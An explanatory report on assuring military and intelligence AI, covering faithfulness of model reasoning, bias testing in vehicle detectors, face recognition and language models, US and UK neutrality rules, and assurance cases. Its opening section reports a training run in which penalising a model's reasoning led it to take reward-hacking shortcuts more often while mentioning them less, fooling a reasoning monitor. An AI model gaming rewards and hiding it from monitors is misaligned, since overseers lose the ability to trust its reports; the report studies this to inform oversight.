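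These tests may understate how faithful written reasoning is on difficult tasks. A model can copy a hint without reasoning, so it has no need to write the hint down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. If a model has to work out fuel for a convoy over six legs, it probably relies on the arithmetic it writes down. But the paper also notes that models can often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and those later steps explain little about how they reached it.

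#### Google's training run

Even useful written reasoning can become less informative during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was used to study reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

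According to figures from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of reward hacking, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less often.

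Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. This was one small run, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the effect is likely to recur because the mechanism is simple. If trainers penalise a model for writing that it took a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. An agency that wants to use a model's written reasoning as evidence should therefore ask the supplier whether training ever rewarded or penalised that text.

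An assurance team that uses a model's reasoning as evidence should test that reasoning, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends. One way is to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. When it investigates misbehaviour, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, treats reasoning transcripts cautiously and compares them with what the model does in similar runs.

The same caution applies when staff ask a model to explain its output afterwards. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines whether models acknowledge that their earlier reasoning influenced them and, as its title indicates, they often do not. In Britain, LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025) warns defence users that machine-written explanations can hide bias or faulty logic. It sensibly recommends training people to question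 these explanations, but an officer who has only the explanation has little to check it against.

### Can testing take the place of explanation?

Where nobody can explain an individual decision, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive relies on testing: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Thorough testing can establish the overall level of risk, which officials can use to judge whether the system is safe and worth having.

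An official who approves a detector is approving thousands of future decisions, so an error rate is more useful than an explanation of any single decision. A commander should normally choose a detector that misses 5% of vehicles without explanation over one that misses 15% but explains its detections with clear heat maps. Requiring explanations could also backfire, because suppliers would provide them whether or not they were faithful to how the detector works, and people might trust them.

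But accountability often concerns a single decision, whereas an error rate describes many. Suppose the detector marks a farm lorry as a tank, the analyst accepts the mark and a missile kills the driver. An investigator who learns that the detector makes this mistake once in 10,000 images still doesn't know whether it was bad luck or a fault that will recur for every lorry with a roof rack. The commander can give little reason for the strike except that the detector is usually right.

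The error rate also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. The detector that relies partly on tracks in the sand could pass every desert test and then miss a tank on a tarmac road in the same desert, in the same daylight and with the same camera. An explanation might expose this weakness before the detector is tried on a road.

The directive addresses both points. On accountability, it places responsibility on people rather than software, and on more people than the operator. The governance chain must identify who answers for each contributing factor, including the correctness of the training data. For every agreed use, someone must set out where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable. The commander would then have to justify relying on the detector, and on whatever else he checked, in those conditions. To help with this, the directive recommends identifying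 alternative sources of information wherever AI advises an operator.

The directive requires teams to limit the system's behaviour in untested conditions, for example by place, time or function. They could restrict the detector to open sand and leave the roads to analysts.

The reply on accountability is only partly convincing. It gives the investigator people to question, but those people may not know why the detector marked the lorry. The reply on conditions works if the team knows which conditions matter, but nobody would think to list "visible tracks" as a limit on the system unless something had drawn attention to them.

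Explanation methods, even unreliable ones, are most useful for suggesting what to test. If a developer's heat maps show red patches behind the tanks, her detector may be relying on the tracks they leave. She can check this without trusting the maps by erasing the tracks from 300 images and running the detector again. If its miss rate rises from 5% to 40%, she has an ordinary test result, which the official who sets the limits on the system can use without knowing anything about heat maps.

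The ministry's argument is weakest for rare events, because it assumes that testing can establish the overall risk. A perfect score on the 30 images of the missile launcher could not rule out a miss rate of nearly 10%, and a convincing explanation of each detection would not lower that figure. The team would have to find more images of launchers, keep people searching the images, or accept that it doesn't know the risk.

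## How is bias detected, and which biases count?

The average result from a large test can mislead if the detector does much worse on some images than on others. Suppose it finds 97% of vehicles in 9,000 test cases from temperate country and 77% in 1,000 cases from desert. The test report gives an average of 95%, so a commander deploying a brigade to the desert would expect the detector to miss five vehicles in every 100, but it would miss 23.

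The 95% figure holds only when there are nine temperate cases for every desert case. With equal numbers of each, the same detector would average 87%.

### How testers look for a gap

Testers first choose which groups or conditions to compare, and they should do so before seeing any results. For the detector, the obvious choices are terrain, season, light and type of camera. For a system that assesses people, they might be sex, age and region of birth. Broad categories can hide a problem, since a detector that works well in the desert and at dusk may still fail in the desert at dusk. Very narrow categories contain too few cases to measure bias reliably.

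The testers then check the data. They count the cases in each condition and look for labelling errors, which can hide a gap or make it look smaller. Suppose the people who labelled the desert images overlooked 100 camouflaged vehicles, and so did the detector. It found 770 of the 1,100 vehicles, or 70%, but its test score is 77% because the answer key lists only 1,000. A second team can find such errors by labelling a sample independently. Labels about people are harder to check, because a label such as "suspicious" on a training image may only record what an officer thought at the time.

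After comparing the error rates, testers have to ask whether chance could explain the difference. For two independent sets of cases, the standard error of the gap is:

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of vehicles found, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. For the detector this comes to about 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on either side of the measured gap. The true gap is therefore probably between 17 and 23 points. With only 30 desert cases, of which the detector found 23, the interval would run from about 5 to 35 points, so the team would know that there was a gap but not how large it was.

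Testing many groups creates false discoveries. If a team compares 50 groups and uses the usual 5% significance level for each, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if the system treats everyone alike (assuming the tests are independent). The team can reduce this risk by using a stricter level or confirming each gap on new data. In very large datasets, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so the team still has to decide how large a gap would matter to the mission or to the people affected.

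If the gap matters, developers can add desert images to the training set, lower the detector's threshold in the desert and accept more false alarms, or restrict the detector to temperate areas. They then have to retest it in both environments on images they haven't used before. Suppose retraining raises the desert detection rate to 90% and lowers the temperate rate to 96%. Desert misses fall from 230 to 100, but the average rises only from 95% to 95.4%, so an official who looks only at averages might conclude that the retraining was hardly worth the money.

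### When fairness measures conflict

A low overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose a border-screening system checks 500,000 innocent people in each of two groups, A and B. It wrongly flags 0.1% of group A (500 people) and 0.5% of group B (2,500 people). The overall false-alarm rate is 0.3%, but an innocent person in group B is five times as likely to be flagged as one in group A.

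The agency could raise the score needed to flag someone in group B until the false-alarm rate there also fell to 0.1%. It would then probably miss more real suspects in that group, and setting different thresholds by ethnicity, for example, could be unlawful. Suppose instead that developers improve the model so that, in both groups, it wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people and catches 90% of real suspects.

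The flags may still not be equally trustworthy. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of each group who really are suspects. If there are 500 suspects in group A and 50 in group B, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Real suspects | 500 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 45 |
| Wrongful flags | 500 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 8% |

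To make flags equally trustworthy in both groups while still catching 90% of suspects, the system would have to cut group B's wrongful flags to 50. But then an innocent person in group A would be ten times as likely to get a wrongful flag as one in group B. The conflict follows from an identity:

f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

Here f is the false-alarm rate, t is the share of suspects caught, p is the base rate and v is the share of flags that are correct. If p differs between groups, then f, t and v cannot all be the same across groups unless the system raises no false alarms or catches nobody. Better engineering can reduce all the errors, but someone must still choose which inequality to accept.

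An innocent traveller cares about the false-alarm rate, while the officer who questions her needs to know how often flags are correct. For screening large numbers of innocent people, equal false-alarm rates across groups are probably the better starting point, because the base rate is usually the least reliable number. For example, an agency that has investigated one community for ten years will know of more suspects there, even if that community doesn't have more than others.

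### What tests of face recognition have found

The best evidence on demographic bias comes from face recognition, largely because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests many companies' algorithms on the same photographs, which the companies cannot see. In 2019 NIST found that most algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* concludes that algorithms have since become much more accurate but that the differences remain.

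In the test described in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an algorithm compares two good frontal portraits of different people and gives a similarity score. A score above a threshold counts as a false match. The testers set one threshold for each algorithm so that its overall false-match rate is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. They then measure the rate among pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, for two sexes, five age groups and five regions.

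The overall false match rate can be very misleading. In *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June, Grother (2026) showed one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550, or roughly 15 times as often. It matched a Polish man with a Ghanaian man about once in a million comparisons or less. Including pairs that are so easy to tell apart lowers the overall rate, but an impostor would sensibly use the passport of someone who resembles him.

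Broad regional categories also hide differences between countries. The same algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 1,600 pairs of men from Vietnam and 1 in 2,700 from Korea. Other algorithms may have different weak points.

These differences matter more in watch-list searches, because the software compares each face with every face on the list. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match on a list of n people is 1 − (1 − f)^n. At the rates above, an innocent young Polish man checked against 100 young Polish men would have a 0.4% chance of a false match, compared with 6% for an innocent young Ghanaian man checked against 100 young Ghanaians. Agencies normally use stricter thresholds for searches, and some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so NIST also tests searches directly. In those tests, Grother reported a false-alarm rate of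 1 in 16 for East Asian women at a threshold meant to produce 1 in 500.

False matches and missed matches have different causes. Misses depend heavily on photo quality, which suffers when dark skin is poorly lit or the camera is at the wrong height for a tall person. NIST found that false match rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups. Better cameras at a checkpoint would therefore reduce misses but probably wouldn't fix the false matches.

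The group that fares worse can also change with age, which an agency would miss if it compared only men with women. Grother reported that, in 3.8 million searches of a gallery of 1.6 million people, men were generally easier to recognise than women, but not in their teens. One algorithm failed to recognise 22.3% of males and 15.5% of females ten years after they were photographed as young teenagers.

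Human review helps less than one might expect. Some police systems always return a fixed number of candidates, say eight. If the person in the photograph isn't in the database, all eight are wrong and the reviewer has to reject every one. Grother points out that algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the reviewer is tired, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar demographic group.

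By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. Even an algorithm with equal error rates for every group could have led to that arrest, because no algorithm could have reliably identified anyone from that picture. Intelligence agencies have the same problem when they search for faces in drone footage shot from a distance.

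### Do language models favour some countries?

Testers look for bias in a language model by writing pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and comparing the answers, because they can rarely just mark an answer as a false match. For example, they ask a model to advise a government after a neighbour seizes a disputed island, then swap the two countries' names and ask again. They repeat this with many scenarios, because answers vary from run to run, and have someone score the advice without knowing which country it was for.

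*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models treated countries differently to some extent, often recommending less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

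A model with that leaning might give a planner in Washington overly aggressive options, and an analyst who used it to predict Beijing's next move might expect too much restraint.

But a model's advice should differ between countries when their allies, weapons and histories differ, so not every difference is a bias. Scenarios with invented countries can help testers identify bias, because they can keep the military balance the same and change only the type of government or the region. The developers have replaced all seven models with much newer ones, so these results are a reason to test the current models but not a guide to which one to buy. An agency should also test with its own prompts and documents, since a model that favours restraint in a short scenario may behave differently after reading 40 pages of intelligence reports.

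### Harm in Britain, objectivity in the United States

Official policies differ on which of these biases matter. The UK Ministry of Defence directive focuses on harm to groups or individuals, including discrimination against people with protected characteristics. It notes that a biased output can cause harm even when a person makes the final decision. Teams must monitor for harm where it may arise and plan how to reduce it, and people of any rank should feel safe raising a concern.

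This approach clearly covers the screening system and the pickup drivers. It can also cover the desert gap, because soldiers may die if the detector misses a tank. A slanted news summary is harder to include unless someone can show whom it harmed. The directive's section on bias doesn't specify whether fairness means equal false-alarm rates or equally trustworthy flags, so a team could satisfy either measure and call its system fair.

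The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy addresses a different concern by banning ideological "tuning". The Department of War gave the CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy defines objectivity only as the absence of tuning that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts", and gives no metric, test questions or pass mark. The criterion makes little sense for the vehicle detector, which doesn't answer prompts.

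The benchmarks do not appear to be public. In February, Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, described them as forthcoming. In March, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon and ODNI wanted to buy a common testing tool and government-specific benchmarks for any AI system, up to top secret. That tool could test objectivity, but its purpose is much broader. In October, GAO still listed objectivity as a primary criterion. The CDAO may have an internal benchmark, but suppliers and researchers cannot check what it measures.

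### The order on "woke AI" and its exemption

The closest thing to a public definition of bias is in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means giving truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

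Because the rule on developers includes the word "intentionally", it wouldn't cover a political slant that a model can pick up from its training data without anyone planning it. The order's text in the Federal Register (2025) also lets suppliers be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instruction that shapes a model's answers.

The White House budget director issued the detailed guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask suppliers for four things: an acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies may also request results from bias tests, including prompt pairs on political topics, if they think they need them, but they can meet the minimum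 requirements without seeing any measurement of neutrality.

The guidance covers the military departments but not national-security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. An army personnel office's unclassified writing assistant probably has to comply, but a classified model that summarises foreign news does not. Vought left national-security systems to other policies, including the Pentagon's Responsible AI pathway. A month later, the January strategy redefined Responsible AI around objectivity and made no exception for national-security systems. The Pentagon's objectivity criterion therefore applies to classified models that the order's guidance exempts, but it is much vaguer than the guidance.

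On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon told its buyers how to apply the order and the guidance. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), compliance is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the contract templates to the risk and context of each purchase. The templates cover the documents suppliers must provide. Nothing in Harper's account suggests the Pentagon has removed the exemption for national-security systems.

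The most specific contract terms come from the US Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible, and recheck their systems every year. The department can withhold payment if they fail to fix a material breach. But the clause sets no maximum gap, and it too exempts national-security systems.

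### The dispute over objectivity

The main argument for these rules is that built-in ideology can distort the quality and accuracy of a model's outputs. This argument is in the order's purpose section, which George Mason University's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, Executive Order 14319* (2025) reproduces. It is a reasonable concern for an intelligence agency, because an officer can't correct for a preference that a supplier has hidden in a model as easily as she can for a newspaper's known politics.

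Critics mostly object to how the government defines and checks neutrality. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) argues that suppliers evaluate themselves, that user complaints may go only to the supplier, and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". She also doubts that the administration applies its principles evenly, citing Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that had produced claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust-denial talking points. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon announced the addition of Grok to GenAI.mil, its in-house generative AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

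Hickok's point about self-evaluation is strong. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance doesn't prohibit any particular model and only requires suppliers to provide information. The Energy Department's clause goes further by requiring the government to approve the test questions, but contractors still run the tests.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". One plausible risk is that suppliers will stop measuring error rates by race for fear that the work will look ideological. The order doesn't require them to stop. The Energy Department asks for demographic and ideological tests in the same sentence, and Pentagon buyers could also request both.

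Truth-seeking and neutrality can also conflict. If the evidence shows that one army shelled a hospital, a summary that gives equal weight to both armies' denials is neutral but misleading. Prompt-pair tests can reward this false balance unless testers first decide which questions have a well-supported answer.

A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asks what objectivity would mean for "assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". Testers can score predictions about an adversary once events have happened, using the same calibration check as for a detector's confidence scores. Targeting priorities have no correct answer to score against, because they depend on how much a commander values speed, ammunition and the lives of people nearby. Once the commander has set those priorities, a benchmark can check whether a model's advice follows them.

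## How are the three kinds of evidence combined into one decision?

An official approving the vehicle detector may get a test report from one team, heat maps from another and a table of error rates by terrain from a third. The Pentagon has traditionally reviewed performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics separately, each against its own checklist, and Kapusta and colleagues explain how separate reviews can miss a fault. Security testers may check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts, and neither finds out that a printed pattern in front of the camera can make the robot swerve. The specialists also describe risk differently. A safety engineer writes about hazards and mishaps, a cybersecurity specialist writes about threats and exploits, and an ethics office may not put numbers on risk.

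An assurance case forces someone to write down how these separate findings fit together.

### The parts of an assurance case

For every system, Kapusta and colleagues take the top-level claim from their definition of assurance, which is that the system achieves its intended outcomes, within a defined scope, without unacceptable risks. That claim is too general to test, so the team has to fill in the details. For the detector, the claim might be that analysts in one brigade can use version 3 to find armoured vehicles in daylight drone images of temperate and desert country, without unacceptable risk to soldiers or civilians.

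The team then divides the claim into sub-claims that it can support with evidence. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe each step of the argument as a conditional: the higher claim is true if the sub-claims are true and the stated assumptions hold. A simple case for the detector could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
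|---|---|---|
| In each terrain, the detector marks at least 90% of armoured vehicles | Test on 10,000 vehicles that the developers have not seen | The test images resemble the brigade's |
| It recognises vehicles by their own features, not their surroundings | Heat maps, then tests with altered backgrounds | The alterations do not confuse the detector by themselves |
| It falsely marks civilian vehicles about equally often in every district | Audit of the training data; false-alarm counts by district | The testers know which vehicles are civilian |
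| Analysts reject at least 19 of every 20 false marks | Trial with the brigade's own analysts | Their workload in the field is no heavier than in the trial |
| The unit notices when conditions change and stops relying on the detector | Tests of the drift alarm; exercises with the unit | Real changes resemble those in the exercises |

The argument is the reason for believing that these five sub-claims are enough. A reviewer might object that they aren't, because the table doesn't cover decoys or poisoned training data. Engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. Other defeaters cast doubt on the evidence (half the test images came from the same flight as the training images) or contradict a sub-claim (last week the detector missed a column of nine tanks). The team can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the system, narrow the claim, or record the doubt as a residual risk and ask the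 responsible official to accept it.

Assumptions need as much attention as claims. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. It works only if the workers' body heat shows through their clothes, so the factory may have to restrict what they wear. Adler and Klaes also suggest attaching a measurable indicator to each important claim and assumption, and checking it after the system enters service. For the analysts' workload, the indicator could be the number of boxes per shift.

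For software that learns from data, Adler and Klaes would require the team to argue both that it has reduced the probability of failure as far as reasonably practicable and that the result meets a target. The detector could meet its 90% target and still fail the first requirement if an obvious improvement would take only a week's work. It could also fail the second by missing the target, even if no one could improve it further.

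### When one finding undermines the others

Suppose this is the detector that finds 97% of vehicles in temperate country but only 77% in desert, and nobody has yet broken down its results by terrain. A developer looks at some heat maps and notices that the red patches often cover the hedge beside a tank more than the tank itself. This is weak evidence, but it gives the people auditing the data something to look for. They find that almost all the vehicles in the training images stood on two temperate training grounds, where crews parked along the hedges, and that hardly any stood in desert.

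If the detector relies on hedges, it should do worse where there are none. The testers can now check this prediction, and when they separate the desert images, they find the 77%. Each finding would be easy to explain away alone. The heat maps could be wrong, the narrow training data might not matter if the detector had learned the shape of a tank, and dust could explain the desert misses. Together, the findings point to one cause, and knowing it helps the team predict where else the detector will fail.

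Researchers have found the same fault in software that recognises military vehicles in radar images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) notes that such software identifies over 99% of the vehicles in a standard dataset, yet can also beat random guessing when shown only background. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on that dataset, which the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA released in the late 1990s. In one experiment, removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and hiding the vehicle cut it to 27%.

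Part of that drop may have come from the editing, because an image with no background is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Swapping one real background for another is a fairer test, and in another study that did this, accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%. These experiments all used one old dataset, and most used fairly small networks and single runs, so the exact figures probably won't apply to a modern detector. But they show that a classifier can get a nearly perfect test score while relying heavily on the background.

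#### Narrowing the claim

The obvious response is to limit the claim to temperate country and approve the detector only for use there. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats claims that hold only within set constraints as a separate category. The brigade's analysts would search the desert images without the detector. If they miss 15% of vehicles when unaided, and there are enough of them, they will do better there than the detector, which misses 23%. The case would then need evidence about staffing and about whatever switches the detector off when a drone crosses into the desert.

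This may not be enough, because the heat maps also cast doubt on the temperate result. Tanks in temperate country can also be in places without hedges, such as a supermarket car park. The 97% figure came from images in which most vehicles were in their usual places, so the team should cut out 1,000 of those vehicles, paste them onto concrete, ploughed soil and village streets, and run the detector again. It should also paste another set beside different hedges to measure how much the pasting itself lowers the detection rate. If the detector still finds about 97% on the new backgrounds, the heat maps were probably misleading and excluding the desert solves the problem. If it finds 80%, the sub-claim about temperate country fails too.

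The team could then narrow the claim again, to vehicles parked beside hedges, but that would be nearly useless because the enemy decides where to park. A restriction works when the army can enforce it, such as a limit on where the brigade flies its drones or a rule about when it switches off the software.

#### Restoring the claim

To support the original claim again, the developers would need desert images from several places, and images from both terrains that show vehicles against varied backgrounds. After retraining, the auditors would check the new data, and the testers would repeat the background swaps and test the new version on fresh images of both terrains. They would also need to repeat the trial with analysts if the new version made different mistakes.

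Suppose the retrained detector finds 900 of 1,000 desert vehicles. The measured rate of 90% meets the target, but the result is uncertain, and at 95% confidence it shows only that the detector finds at least about 88% of such vehicles. The developers can improve the detector further, or the team can ask for a lower target. Lowering the target is legitimate if the commander agrees that 88% is good enough for the mission. If the developers could lower it themselves after seeing the score, they could make any result pass.

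### The Pentagon's three-phase process

Kapusta and colleagues drew on an earlier MITRE process to set out how a programme should build such a case. They divide the work into three phases and expect teams to move back and forth between them.

In the first phase, *prepare for assurance*, the team writes down what the mission needs, how the system works, how people might misuse it and who is accountable. It defines the claims and decides what evidence each one needs and how reviewers will decide whether to accept the case. It also plans how to monitor the system in service. This phase produces documents about the system, a list of claims and an assurance plan, which sets out the tasks, people, dates and budget.

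Deciding on the evidence is probably the most useful part of this phase, because the team does it before anyone knows the results. A team that has promised 90% in each terrain can't later offer the detector's 95% average instead.

In the second phase, *establish assurance*, the team repeatedly plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, fixes what it can and checks that the fixes worked. Assessments include audits, surveys, simulations and inspections as well as tests, so the heat maps and the data audit count as evidence alongside the error rates. The team looks for problems in early rounds and measures performance in realistic conditions in later ones. Reviewers then examine the assurance case, and someone with authority accepts it. The phase produces an assured system, an approved plan and the finished assurance cases.

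*Maintain assurance*, the third phase, lasts as long as the system is in use. Staff monitor the detector, collect complaints from analysts, control which version each unit has, investigate incidents, and reassess the system at regular intervals and after major changes, all in parallel. They keep monitoring and incident records and an up-to-date plan. Acceptance depends on this work. If the detector were moved to snow-covered country, for example, the team would return to an earlier phase.

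The framework lets programmes reuse documents they already have, such as safety analyses and cybersecurity reports, which should avoid some repeated testing. But it sets no pass marks, prescribes few methods and assigns no roles. According to the paper, programmes will need more detail before they can apply it. Teams must also repeat the second phase until they obtain acceptance. The written steps don't include a point at which a team gives up, so a manager determined to get acceptance could respond to each rejection by submitting more paperwork.

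#### MITRE's pilots

*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) describes five quick pilots of the earlier MITRE process, which offer some evidence that the approach is workable. The pilots covered a policy search tool, a system that recommends courses of action, an augmented-reality microscope, a biometric system and a hospital robot that finds a patient, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record.

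The team's first analysis found two especially worrying hazards. The robot could measure the wrong patient, or it could get lost. The developers redesigned the software so that the robot would confuse two patients only if several unlikely failures coincided, and they added an independent system to check its position. The team then repeated the process and listed 58 risks for the completed robot. The new parts had introduced new ways to fail, which the developers had planned for. After tests in simulation, on the robot and with people, the team judged that the risks were adequately controlled.

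The pilot involved no adversary and covered only the work before deployment. The team wrote plans for monitoring and updating the robot but didn't carry them out, so the pilot provides little evidence about the maintenance phase, where a changing military system would need the most help.

The other pilots suggest limits too. In one, some problems came from the designers' poor use of specialist knowledge about the task, which no standard metric would have detected. Robbins and colleagues also found that developers, users and assessors had different priorities and used the same terms differently, so the process took a lot of discussion.

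### The system card for British national security

Intelligence agencies buy many of their AI systems, so the supplier often holds evidence that the agency needs. Powell and Oswald, at the Alan Turing Institute, designed their framework for this situation. They considered full argument-based assurance cases and found that these put useful pressure on suppliers to support their claims. But they thought such cases were hard to write, hard for outsiders to follow and too different from one another to compare. They proposed a structured system card instead, with the completed card serving as the assurance case. It has six parts:

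- Summary: what the system does, who is responsible for it and the main findings, possibly with red, amber or green ratings.
- Mission and law: why the agency needs the system, whether it could do the job without AI, and its legal basis. The agency completes this part alone.
- Supply chain: who built each component, and where the data, models and hardware came from. The agency and the supplier complete this part together.
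- Performance and security: test results for different conditions and groups, the reasons for choosing those measures, and reports from red-teaming. The agency will usually need to add its own tests, because a supplier can't fully reproduce the conditions of use.
- Ethics: fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy, a provisional list taken from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.
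- Future reviews: staff training, monitoring, and dates for updates and for the next review.

The card covers all three kinds of evidence, but it sorts them by subject. The detector's desert result would go under performance, and the origin of its training images under supply chain. The heat maps would probably go under ethics, as evidence of transparency. Under the instructions, people should explain how their ethical evidence supports the stated goal, but nothing on the card requires anyone to connect the hedges in the heat maps with the missing desert images. A written argument would at least have a place for that connection, but with the card, a reviewer has to make it by reading and understanding all the parts.

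Powell and Oswald want different people to fill in and assess each card. One interviewee suggested a board with technical, legal and ethical expertise to advise a senior officer. Others warned that there are too few such experts to review every system, and approvers may be reluctant to take responsibility for a system that no one person fully understands. Contracts can give the agency a right to audit the supplier and require the supplier to report faults. They can also require time-stamped copies of the system, which an investigator would need after a strike that goes wrong.

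#### GCHQ's Bailo and the question of adoption

The framework builds on Bailo, GCHQ's platform for managing machine-learning models. GCHQ's *What is Bailo?* describes it as a central repository that helps staff find and reuse models and enforces consistent reviews. Powell and Oswald recommended adding separate workspaces where suppliers and agencies could complete and review system cards.

Bailo already requires two approvals for each new release of a model, one from a technical reviewer and one from a senior responsible officer. However, under GCHQ's instructions, the model's owner chooses both reviewers. Owners also periodically review the model cards, according to GCHQ's *Model Card Lifecycle Review*. This is convenient because owners know their models best, but a busy owner may prefer a reviewer who asks few questions. GCHQ may have other checks that it doesn't describe in public.

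In January 2024, Powell and Oswald's *AI Assurance for UK National Security* urged agencies and suppliers to try the system card immediately on real systems. Nearly three years later, no British agency appears to have published the results of a trial or announced that it has adopted the card, though one may be using it in secret. The Defence AI Centre's handbook also calls for system cards, so the general idea has spread, but that isn't evidence that anyone uses this template.

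### Trade-offs between the strands

An assurance case can show that two goals conflict, but someone still has to choose between them. Robbins and colleagues recommend looking for such conflicts at the start, when the design is still easy to change.

Suppose the team lowers the detector's threshold in the desert. It now finds 92% of vehicles there instead of 77%, but the number of false marks in a shift rises from 200 to 600. At ten seconds each, the analyst spends 100 minutes on them instead of 33. If she gets tired and rejects only 17 in 20 instead of 19, she passes on 90 false targets rather than 10. The system then meets the sub-claim about detection but no longer meets the one about analysts. Two teams that each reported only on their own part might miss this tradeoff.

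Measuring unfair bias can conflict with privacy. To check whether the detector falsely marks one community's trucks more often, testers need to know each driver's community, and an agency may have good reasons not to collect that information. It could compare districts instead, as in the table, though this will miss bias within a mixed district.

#### Explanations that reveal secrets

A supplier's explanation of how its product works could help a competitor, just as a detailed explanation of the detector's failures could help an enemy. Adler and Klaes consider a modular case, in which a supplier states what its component guarantees and under what assumptions but hides the supporting argument. They conclude that this approach has limits, because an outsider with different knowledge might spot a counterargument the supplier missed. They regard the conflict between trade secrets and safety as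 fundamental.

Powell and Oswald propose having security-cleared people on the supplier's side and inspecting sensitive material under controlled access. This lets a few reviewers examine the whole case, but it excludes most of the people who might find a fault.

Operators need less detail. The analyst has to know that the detector is unreliable on bare ground, but she doesn't need a list of the camouflage patterns that defeat it. Even that warning would help an enemy who obtained it, but withholding it from her would be worse, because she would trust the detector when it found nothing in images she ought to search.

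#### A good total with a failed part

Senior officials want short summaries, but an average score can hide a poor result. If the detector scores 9 out of 10 for safety, 8 for explainability and 2 for bias, its average is a respectable 6.3. The same can happen with red, amber and green ratings, or with the maturity scores that some national laboratories use. In an assurance case, the top claim depends on every necessary sub-claim, so a very good result for one can't compensate for the failure of another.

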